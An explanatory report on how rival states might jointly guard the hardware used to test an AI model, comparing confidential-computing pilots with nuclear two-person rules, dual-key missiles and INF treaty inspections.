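# Two-person rules and dual control for shared AI evaluation hardware

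## Why would rival states share custody of AI test hardware?

In shared custody of AI test hardware, two rival states jointly guard the computers used to test one state's AI model, so that neither can reach the machines alone. So far this has only been proposed. The closest existing practice is the guarding of nuclear weapons, where two-person rules forbid anyone to be alone with a warhead.

Suppose state A has built a powerful model, and state B wants to know before its release whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A agrees to a test. Technicians load the model onto a single rack, a cabinet of servers about the height of a person, and B's specialists question the model. The model owner is A together with the company that developed the model. B is the evaluator. The host is whoever controls the building, its electricity and its staff, and may be A, B or a third state.

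Rival states might accept such a test for much the same reason they have accepted arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI if it cannot check that others are doing the same. One rule the paper considers would require developers to test how much their most advanced models could help someone with weapons of mass destruction before any large-scale release.

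### What each side could lose

A's main worry is theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards without A's consent, and A cannot undo the loss.

B also has secrets to protect, since its test questions may reveal what its scientists know about pathogens or breaking into computer networks. The questions also lose their value once A has seen them, because A can then train the model to pass. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a statement from Google DeepMind, compare this to a student peeking at an exam paper. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the evaluator's privacy also affects trust, since outsiders have trouble relying on an evaluation, or on the evaluator's independence, when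 that privacy was inadequate.

Either state could also falsify the result. A could load a weaker model than the one it means to release, or change the answers between the rack and B's screen. B could alter the record to make a harmless model look dangerous.

Simpler arrangements leave at least one state exposed. If A keeps the model at home and B sends questions over a network, A can read the questions and B cannot be sure which model is answering. If A ships the weights to B, B can copy them. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a post by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes much the same dilemma between AI companies and outside testers. Moving the rack to a third state only partly solves the problem, because that state then controls access to the building, and A and B must each consider whether it would let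 the other in.

### What the chip protects

Some of the protection that both sides want already exists in commercial processors. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. On A and B's rack, a test inside a TEE would run roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each layer of software it loads, from the start-up code to the test program. The fingerprint is a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes even one character of the software.
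2. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer placed in the chip. This signed statement about the hardware and software is an attestation.
3. A and B each compare the attestation with the software they approved beforehand. If anything differs, they send nothing.
4. If everything matches, A sends the weights and B sends the questions, both in encrypted form, through channels that end inside the protected area.
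5. The main processor decrypts them there. Before it writes any of this data out to the separate memory chips on the circuit board, it encrypts it again with a key that stays inside the processor. An administrator who copies the contents of those memory chips gets scrambled data.
6. The program releases the results to the parties entitled to them, and the machine erases the rest.

Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* lists the parties that such a system shuts out: the host's operating system, other customers on the same machine, the cloud provider and even the customer who owns the project. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a study of how much confidential computing slows AI models down, adds the physical owner of the hardware. That is accurate for an owner who has only an administrator's password, but it overstates the protection against one who opens the case and attaches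 a probe.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks from the threats their trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to withstand, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a 2025 press report. The report describes an attack that requires a small circuit in a memory slot, a compromised operating system and about three minutes.

The exclusion probably has both commercial and technical reasons. TEEs were developed around the needs of companies that rent computers from a cloud firm and worry about hackers, other tenants or a prying administrator. The cloud firm's fences and guards deal with burglars, and the firm would ruin its own business if it physically probed its machines for customers' data. Stronger memory protection also slows the processor. Encryption hides data, but it does not by itself stop someone from recording an encrypted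 block and putting the old copy back later. To catch that, the processor has to keep a running record for every block of memory and check it at each access. Cloud customers have mostly been content without this protection, but rival states can't take the host's good conduct for granted, because the host may be the one tampering with the hardware.

Attestation raises a separate difficulty because both sides must trust whoever made the chip and installed the signing key. If A is the United States and B is China, Chinese evaluators would be relying on an American company's key, with little to check it against. Gu (2026) notes that Nvidia gives its customers high-level overviews of confidential computing on its graphics processors, the chips that run most AI computation, but leaves many technical details undefined.

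### Confidential tests between friendly parties

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined tried a test of this kind. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, as far as they knew, it was the first practical use of the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip for an AI evaluation across two organisations. The protected machine ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with the H100.

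The procedure relied on agreement between people as much as on encryption. Each organisation supplied a fake version of its secret asset in the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes and submitted it with policies on its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations then read the code, checked the attestation and signed their approval. The weights and questions went to the protected machine only after both had signed. The machine returned the result to the researcher and shut down. A shared log let each side review what the other had done.

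With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers ran for 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 per cent of the total, and people spent the rest writing and approving the job. Trask and colleagues regard the time people took to agree as their main finding, and want to shorten it. Two hostile states would surely take longer, since each would search the other's code for tricks.

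The pilot put no real secrets at risk. It used GPT-2, a small and openly available model, in place of Anthropic's, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer of a leading model would want to hide. The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can agree on a confidential run and carry it out, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the setup would resist a determined thief.

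A test with real secrets followed in 2026. OpenMined reports that AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. According to Isaac and colleagues, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The computation ran on Google's own cloud, so Google both owned the model and hosted the test. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes the platform as suitable for parties that distrust each other, and the platform does withhold the data from an operator with full administrative rights. But this protection covers only accounts and software, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper physically with the servers.

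Trask and colleagues write that their design requires no trust in the cloud provider, because attestation guarantees the state of the machine. They also concede that the parties must trust whoever runs the service that checks the attestation, which in the pilot meant Nvidia and Microsoft. A British institute and an American company had decent grounds for accepting this. If one of them cheated, the other could go to court or complain to an allied government, and the cheat would lose a partner. This is the largest difference from a test between hostile states, where an intelligence service would count stealing the weights as a success and could bring equipment and patience that few commercial thieves have.

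Even friendly governments rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit the model to the UK body before its launch in September 2026, though it gave access to similar American organisations.

### A data centre that neither side controls

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a neutral mutually verified data centre for rivals. The parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure it together, and would use it for highly sensitive computations without either of them having access to the data. This definition implies that nothing could enter or leave without both sides' consent. If one state could carry in a spare memory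 module alone, or carry out a discarded drive, it could get around the other safeguards.

The proposal also addresses the risk that A might bring a less dangerous model in place of its real one. As A trains or runs its models, verified equipment in A's own data centres produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that each identify a piece of data without revealing it. Later A brings the weights to the neutral site, where a computer checks them against the earlier commitment. A match shows B that these are the weights A was using. B's secret tests then run on them, and the two states receive only the results.

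Harack and colleagues see two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing features of existing chips, and the other uses new devices that record network traffic. They think a state could use both in parallel, so that the scheme would still work if one failed.

This arrangement is still only a design. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, but they list the methods for doing so, along with a roadmap for the neutral site, as research still to be done. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also list open problems, including how to build small clusters of computers that two parties can physically secure together. They expect technical verification methods to remain open to evasion until such problems see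 real progress.

Joint guarding also cannot reveal a weakness that the manufacturer hid in a chip before delivery, no matter how many guards there are or how long they watch. Harack and colleagues write that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of an advanced chip once it has been made, and that any methods that may exist would destroy it.

### Steps between Washington and Beijing

The official contacts of autumn 2026 fall well short of a shared site. In late September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to report incidents.

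The US and China came closest to joint testing on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this, though, without either giving the other access to its models.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of these announcements includes a shared test site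 or access to the other side's models. The two governments had scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and the presidents were due to meet again in mid-December.

American export policy could hinder a shared site even if both governments wanted one. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including access through computing power rented in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rack of the newest American chips under partly Chinese control might well need an exemption.

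Joint guarding would slow every repair and bring a rival's staff physically close to the machine that both states are trying to protect. Before accepting these drawbacks, a model owner or an evaluator would want to know what joint guarding adds to the chip's own protection.

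## What do nuclear two-person rules require?

Nuclear custody is the most developed example of joint guarding, although both guards work for the same government. In the United States, the Departments of Defense and Energy share the work. According to a Department of Defense handbook, the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration designs, builds and dismantles the weapons and transports them to and from the armed forces. Each department has its own two-person rule.

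### The rule and the editions in force

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires the armed forces to have at least two authorised people present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain components that each service designates. They must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed", and they must know and understand the safety and security requirements that apply. A specific safety rule can allow exceptions.

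The wording has hardly changed in thirty years, although the Department of Defense's 1996 edition mentions only whole weapons. It exempts alert flying, presumably because some of the aircraft had only one seat.

The edition in force is the 2014 manual with its fourth set of changes, which took effect on 7 May 2021. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of such documents, still showed it as current in July 2026. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War.)

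The manual implements a shorter Department of Defense policy document. From 2013 that document was a directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), where "surety" means safety, security and control taken together. On 17 December 2024 the department replaced it with an instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). In the department's press release, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official said the earlier surety standards had not changed substantively since 1960. The new standards cover unauthorised access by digital as well as physical means. The instruction keeps older implementing documents in force until they are replaced, so staff still follow the 2014 manual.

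The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order approved on 5 August 2026, requires every organisation responsible for work on nuclear explosives to apply what it calls the two-person concept. Staff assigned to this work must also train every year on the concept's purpose and their duties under it.

### Why presence is not enough

A nuclear two-person rule is broken if only one of the two people present understands the task. For example, a technician might open a weapon to replace a part while a guard with no technical training stands alongside. The guard would notice if the technician pocketed a component, but couldn't tell whether a cable had gone back into the right connector.

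The required knowledge depends on the job, so the same two people might be a valid team for moving a weapon and an invalid one for opening it. A U.S. Air Force instruction, which cites an older reliability regulation than the one now in force, spells this out. Each member of a team must:

- hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military's screening scheme for nuclear duties;
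- know the nuclear surety requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly;
- have completed nuclear surety training;
- have an assignment to perform the task.

The word "promptly" matters because someone who realizes only that evening that a step was wrong has detected the error too late to stop it.

Written procedures make prompt detection more realistic. The Department of Energy requires staff to follow approved written procedures, which the laboratories that designed the weapon must review and accept. A second person can therefore compare each action with the next written step and object to a departure without first guessing the colleague's intent. The procedures must also mark points where staff can safely interrupt the work. Each item used in the work needs specific approval, and staff must keep unapproved movable items out of the area,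 so an unfamiliar tool is already a reason to stop.

The Department of Defense manual limits the number of people performing an operation to the minimum the operation needs. Each additional person could notice a mistake but would also have a chance to tamper, so adding watchers would not necessarily help.

### No-lone zones, entry lists and double locks

A no-lone zone applies the two-person rule to a place as well as a task. No one may enter or occupy the area alone, even if no work is under way, because a person alone there could do harm. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction defines access as being close enough to a weapon to have the opportunity to tamper with it or damage it, whether or not the person touches anything.

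The two people also need to see each other and the weapon, because each has a duty to detect what the other is doing. If one of them is behind a row of cabinets, neither can do this, even though both are in the zone. A head count at the door therefore can't confirm that they have line of sight.

The 2024 instruction defines authorised access as being close to the weapon, through proper control measures, to carry out a specific authorised mission. A guard should therefore check what each person has come to do, as well as whether their name is on the entry list. For example, clearance to repair the lights on Tuesday does not authorise an electrician to be near the weapon on Wednesday.

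Visitors without nuclear certification may still have to come near nuclear weapons. A Department of Defense manual (1996) did not count a person as having access if an escort or guard was present. This makes ordinary maintenance possible, but the escort has to understand the visitor's work well enough to notice when it goes wrong.

Two combination locks secure a store when nobody is inside. Each of two people knows one combination, so neither can open the door alone. This is dual control, an arrangement in which an action needs two separately held keys, codes or consents. Written copies of the combinations also have to be kept apart, since an officer with both in a desk drawer could open the store alone. Each lock needs several authorised holders to cover illness and leave, and nobody should move from one group to the other without a change of combination.

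A lock works even when staff are tired or distracted. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), in its provisions on accidental detonation, says staff should remove a hazard where they can, then rely on engineered features, and use administrative measures where engineering won't do. By that ranking, a double lock is better than a sign forbidding lone entry. Once the door is open, though, the lock gives no further protection, so the two people have to watch each other.

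The armed forces also sometimes separate the parts of a weapon system. The Department of Defense manual describes removing critical components and storing them securely elsewhere until an authenticated order to use the weapon arrives, so that a thief who gets into one store has only an incomplete system. The detailed rules for locks and entry are in a separate, classified security manual.

### Screening the people

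A dishonest technician working in a pair needs the partner to help, or at least to be inattentive. Reliability screening is meant to make a willing partner harder to find.

The Department of Defense requires certification for people who have physical access to a nuclear weapon, control access to one, or handle sealed authenticators, the code materials that confirm an order is genuine. *DOD Instruction 5210.42* (President and the Bomb, 2017) also requires certification for specified jobs involving nuclear command systems and special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium.

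The 1996 Department of Defense manual emphasised allegiance, integrity, trustworthiness, conduct and behaviour. A rival state's officer cannot offer allegiance, and even an honest officer might have orders to copy the model.

The 2024 Department of Defense instruction calls for continuous evaluation because a single background check would miss problems that arise later, such as heavy debts or contact from a foreign intelligence service. The Department of Energy has a comparable scheme, the Human Reliability Program.

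U.S. Air Force doctrine includes the two-person concept alongside this screening and permissive action links, which are coded locks inside the weapons. Each measure covers some of the others' weaknesses. A coded lock can't stop someone from damaging the outside of a weapon, and screening can't identify everyone who will later become a threat.

### Checking for tampering

Nuclear custodians also examine the hardware, because people watching can miss things. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires routine checks that the devices controlling a weapon's use still meet their specifications and that nobody has altered them. It also requires measures against components that arrive from suppliers with malicious content already in them.

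Military test flights show how such checks can work together. The armed forces test delivery systems with assemblies that look like real warheads and use many of the same parts, but cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Staff must make sure that no one has mistakenly put a live warhead in place of the test assembly. The Department of Defense manual prescribes three methods in combination:

- Staff inspect tamper-evident seals, where the weapon has them, for the right serial numbers and for damage or alteration. Such a seal is meant to show that someone has opened something, but does not prevent the opening.
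- They look for deliberate differences between a test assembly and a real weapon, such as engraved markings and electrical characteristics.
- They measure radiation several times, as close as practical to the test.

Each method makes up for a limit of the others. An intact seal proves little if someone applied it to the wrong object, and a radiation reading doesn't show who has handled the assembly. A long interval between the last check and the test also gives someone time to make a substitution. These checks guard against a terrible mistake by one's own side, so they don't show how well the seals would resist a foreign intelligence service.

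### When someone breaks the rule

The U.S. Air Force instruction requires a report whenever someone is alone in a no-lone zone and could have interfered with a weapon, a weapon system or a component certified as critical, even if there is no evidence that they did. For example, if one technician steps outside and leaves a colleague alone beside an open weapon, the unit must report it.

It would be hard to run the rule any other way, because skilled tampering may leave no visible trace.

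After a report, staff still need to restore confidence in the weapon. The Department of Energy has a procedure for a related problem, when a nuclear explosive is no longer in a condition covered by approved instructions. Staff must stop work and leave the device safe and stable. Before they resume, the design laboratory must issue special instructions, certified safety specialists must review them, and the site must complete its process for approving changes. The procedure addresses safety, but the same steps would make sense after suspected sabotage.

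The Department of Defense permits deviations from its safety rules in an emergency. It sets limits on giving up US custody, using a weapon without a valid order and jettisoning one, but not on departing from the two-person rule. A single guard might therefore be alone beside a weapon during a fire without breaking the rules.

Inspections provide a slower check. The armed services must inspect every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least once every 24 months, unless the department grants a waiver. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction requires that the responsible assistant secretary be notified of an unsatisfactory rating within 24 hours of the formal debriefing. These documents are good evidence of what staff must do but weaker evidence of actual practice, and nuclear units have sometimes failed to follow their own procedures.

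### Knowing enough to spot a wrong act

A team member needs knowledge to recognise sabotage, but some of that knowledge would also help a saboteur. The Department of Defense keeps certain people off the teams to limit the risk from the most dangerous knowledge.

Sigma 14 is a Department of Energy category for information about how vulnerable nuclear weapons are to deliberate unauthorised detonation, including ways to bypass their safeguards. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of the systems that control a weapon's use. An order from the Department of Energy (2010) restricts both categories to people with a verified need to know, because the information could significantly help an adversary set off a weapon or prevent its authorised use.

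The 2013 Department of Defense directive barred anyone with Sigma 14 access from serving on a two-person control team that may give access to a nuclear weapon. The bar began six months after the directive took effect, presumably to give units time to reassign staff. The directive is no longer in force, but the 2024 Department of Defense instruction kept the bar, which applies regardless of a person's reliability record. The instruction also requires the armed services to track people who have received a Sigma 14 briefing. The bar does not mention Sigma 15, but the armed services must be notified when their personnel gain access to either category.

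The bar suggests the department doubts that an ordinary partner could restrain such an expert. Someone who knows a weapon's weak points might need only a moment, or might disguise a harmful step as a routine one. Briefing both team members on the same weaknesses would help each recognise an attack, but it would also put two people who know how to carry one out next to the weapon.

Dividing the knowledge can ease this problem. Team members learn what the correct procedure looks like, while specialists study possible attacks away from the weapon. The Department of Energy requires evaluations of tools, test equipment, facilities and working processes against credible threats. Specialists can then add a precaution to the procedure, such as photographing a connector before touching it, without telling the technicians which attack it blocks.

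This works only against attacks that require someone to break procedure. If a supplier has sabotaged a replacement part, two conscientious technicians may install it exactly as instructed. The division would also be harder to maintain for AI hardware, because researchers openly publish attacks on processors and no state could keep a list of everyone who has read them.

### Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys

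US communications security has a similar rule, called two-person integrity, for its most sensitive cryptographic keys, the secret values that scramble and unscramble messages. In its usual form, the rule requires two authorised people to be present whenever someone handles the keys, each able to detect a wrong procedure. The keys stay in a container with two locks, and no one person may know both combinations.

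Keys resemble model weights more closely than warheads do, because a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing. Someone who photographs a list of keys can put it back, and its owner may go on using it for years without knowing.

This happened in the case of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling key material to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. The FBI arrested him in 1985. Popular accounts often credit the case with bringing about two-person integrity, which is plausible but not established. Walker's work let him copy keys unobserved, and the Navy had good reason to tighten its procedures afterwards. But the timing alone doesn't show that the case created the rule, and nuclear forces were already using two-person control before his arrest. Walker also recruited another Navy radioman, which shows that a spy can look for accomplices.

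### What the rules take for granted

American two-person rules assume that both people serve one government. The same authorities screen them, train them and decide what counts as a wrong act. If they disagree, their shared chain of command can settle it. The U.S. Air Force instruction refers to separate criteria for foreign nationals, so the Air Force does take a team member's nationality into account. But even when allies are involved, the Department of Defense requires the US to keep custody of the weapons until there is a valid order, including in an emergency.

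A mixed pair, with one member answering to each rival state, would have no common superior. Each member's loyalty would reassure their own state but worry the other. The duty to detect wrong acts could still apply, perhaps more easily than among colleagues, because each member would expect the other to cheat. The reliability certificate would not work, because neither state would trust the other's assurance that its member was reliable.

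The rules also focus on a lone insider. In the Air Force's wording, a violation begins when one individual has an opportunity to tamper. A second person offers no protection if both members agree to steal something. To prevent accidental detonations, the Department of Energy requires at least two independent protective measures against each credible chain of events, and it counts measures that only work together as one. By that reasoning, a pair of guards is a single measure, because each depends on the other's honesty.

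Neither department promises complete protection. The Department of Energy acknowledges that no one can guarantee the absolute assurance that "prevent" implies, and the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an unwanted event.

Finally, the rules rely on armed help being close by. The Department of Defense manual refers to fences, guard forces and response forces, and its security aims include recapturing a lost weapon. Many protective measures are meant to delay an intruder until help arrives, and the Department of Energy classifies how long its use-control equipment should do so. This delay is useful only if the people responding can be trusted. At a shared AI site, the nearest armed guards would probably belong to the host, so if the host were the one breaking in, the other state's technician would have nobody to call for help.

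## How have governments shared custody with each other before?

The domestic rules require two people from one government to be present with a weapon. Governments have also shared control with each other. Britain and the United States held separate keys to the same missiles. The Soviet Union and the United States each let the other's inspectors live under escort near its missile plants. In Europe, two inspectorates seal the same containers of nuclear material. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the two sides disagree.

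### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in England, each with a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles and American personnel maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*.

The US and British governments agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision. Twigge and Scott (2000) explain in *The Other Other Missiles of October* how a dual-key system gave each a physical veto. Orders travelled down two chains of command, one through the US Strategic Air Command and the other through the Air Ministry in London and RAF Bomber Command. At the launch site, a British officer needed an order from London to turn the key that started the launch sequence, and an American officer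 needed one from Washington to turn the key that armed the warhead.

The original plan created a further barrier by keeping the warheads in central stores until a crisis. But preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours with warheads from the store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours with warheads from the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if the warheads were already fitted. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the allies decided to keep the warheads on the missiles.

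This weakened the American claim to custody. US Secretary of State Christian Herter was warned that it was hard to speak of exclusive American possession when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". Britain held the other key, so it could make the same claim.

The keys weren't fully reliable. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

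Both governments had a veto, but the British veto was stronger in practice. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott consider it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have fired a Thor against British wishes. They think it was perhaps not impossible for a British crew to arm one without American consent, though they found no suggestion that any crew considered it. A host that supplied most of the people at a shared AI site would have a similar advantage.

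If the keyholders disagreed, the missile would not launch, which is the safe outcome. At an AI test site, the same deadlock would favour whichever state preferred no result. A model owner that expected its model to fail could withhold its key.

The two keys also protected only against an unauthorised launch, which either the British or the American officer could prevent by refusing to turn a key. They would not have stopped a technician from studying the warhead during maintenance. Similar access to an AI model may be enough to steal it, because a thief needs only a copy.

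### American weapons on allied runways

Elsewhere in NATO, American custody often depended on very few guards. Members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases in Europe in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, quotes an account of what such visitors saw in Germany and Turkey. Foreign pilots sat in aircraft that were ready for take-off and carried working American nuclear weapons. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German base was asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

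The chapter attributes this account to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reporting after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy ordered tighter control in June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, so the chapter is wrong to give the crisis as his reason. The congressional visit is a more likely influence, since the committee reported its concerns to Kennedy in early 1961.

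Kennedy's order called for technical means of keeping the weapons in NATO under American control, whether American or allied forces held them. This led to the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), the lock requires two different codes, entered at the same time or close together, so that no one can arm a weapon alone. The first type had a four-digit code, while later types had codes of up to twelve digits and locked out anyone who entered too many wrong ones.

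The locks also addressed a fear about American officers. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, Wiesner worried that a local commander under pressure might use a weapon, believing that Washington would approve if it understood the situation. Requiring a code from higher command would restrain that officer as well as an allied pilot.

Maintenance was the main engineering problem. Technicians who exposed the lock to replace its power supply might learn the code, so using one code for every weapon would have been dangerous. One option was to give each small batch of weapons its own code, which would limit the damage from a leak.

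Before the locks, the United States had legal custody of the weapons but in some places did little more than watch them. The locks gave it a physical veto over detonation. An ally could still veto its own part in an attack by refusing to let its pilots fly. The locks also made a stolen weapon much harder to use, though they did not stop anyone from carrying it away.

Encryption does much the same for a stolen copy of model weights. But a weapon can stay locked until it is used, while the processor has to decrypt a model's weights before the test can begin. People would therefore need to guard the rack most closely while the model is running.

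### Rivals at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and let each side watch one of the other's missile plants around the clock. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets monitored a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) says each side was allowed up to 30 inspectors and the monitoring ended on 31 May 2001. Neither country had accepted such an inspection of its arms factories before, according to *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

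The Americans at Votkinsk worked in a compound of about two and a half acres, roughly 50 yards outside the plant's main exit. They could watch the road and the railway, patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and inspect vehicles leaving the plant that might be carrying a banned missile. They had no general right to walk around the factory, so the host kept its production secrets.

American policy required the inspectors to work in pairs. Soviet escorts and interpreters were also present for every measurement, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The inspectors recorded their measurements on agreed forms and compiled them into a monthly report with two originals, one for each country. Since both governments had the same figures, neither could easily change them later.

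The escorts also controlled the inspectors' free time. Inspectors had to ask a day in advance to leave the compound, the Soviets often refused, and an escort came on every trip.

At Magna, Soviet inspectors walked the fence around a 185-acre plant, where 400 to 500 vehicles entered or left each week. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was as large as the first stage of an American Pershing II missile, and American escorts confirmed the measurements. The Americans also checked what the inspectors brought with them. When the prefabricated Soviet monitoring building arrived, American officials inspected it at the airport before sending it to the site.

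Each government had a reason to behave well, because how it treated inspectors at its plant affected how its own inspectors were treated at the other. Site commanders met regularly to settle small problems. They passed harder ones to their governments, which took them to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that met in Geneva. In December 1989 the two countries signed a detailed agreement on equipment, patrols and measurements.

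A serious dispute followed weeks later. The Votkinsk plant had made the banned SS-20 missile and also assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Americans had installed CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured a missile's second stage, to tell the two missiles apart without opening every railcar. The Soviets raised objections about the storage of data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety.

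On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets had not yet accepted the scanning system as ready. Both sides agreed to leave the car in a building inside the American compound, under constant American observation, while officials in the two capitals discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that they were moving the car out.

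The American commander declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister for a visual check, which they did. Two more railcars left that day without a scan, although the inspectors examined them by hand. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of March, CargoScan was imaging railcars under revised procedures.

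The dispute shows that the Americans could watch but could not physically stop a missile from leaving. They kept the railcar for eight days only because the Soviets agreed to wait, and the missile left once that agreement ended. A disagreement over Thor would have kept the missile where it was.

This weakness was tolerable for missiles. A single doubtful railcar would hardly have changed the military balance, and the United States could protest, demand another inspection or respond at Magna. A protest is much less useful after someone has carried away a drive holding a copy of a model or B's test questions, because either would be hard to recover.

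### Why rivals usually send their own inspectors

The INF arrangement is typical of treaties between two states. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies a dataset from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an international institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time.

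These percentages appear to be shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9 per cent. A few American-Soviet agreements with many inspection provisions could therefore strongly affect the result.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a practical reason for the pattern. Two countries can inspect each other, but a treaty with many members would need an unworkable number of separate arrangements. They also think a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and recommend a new inspectorate for any multilateral AI treaty.

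For a site shared by only two states, the record makes mixed staffing look more natural than handing everything to an outside body, but it doesn't show that mixed staffing is more secure. The dataset describes what governments were willing to sign, and an inspector's nationality is weak evidence of how much the host let that inspector see or touch.

### What inspectors missed in FT-34

At Votkinsk, the inspectors mostly had to distinguish one large missile from another. Confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead requires closer access, which exposes more of the host's secrets. The United States measured this trade-off in a 1967 field test called FT-34. The US government had offered to destroy some nuclear weapons under observation if the Soviet Union did the same, and it wanted to know what Soviet inspectors would learn.

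The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a test that used 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. Twenty-six Americans, all but one serving military officers, played the foreign inspectors after ten days of training. Apart from two chief inspectors, they worked in teams of two or four at four nuclear weapons plants. They examined the weapons beforehand and the materials afterwards, but they did not see workers take the weapons apart.

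The teams had four levels of access, each adding to the one before. Specialists counted the classified facts exposed over the whole exercise, including the tours of the plants.

| Access to the weapons | Correct answers, all objects | Fakes recognised | Classified items exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside only, with size and weight | 48% | 3% | 34 |
| Also a look through open access doors, and Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 |
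| Also photographs and more advanced radiation detectors | 75% | 53% | 60 |
| Also X-ray images | 80% | 62% | 112 |

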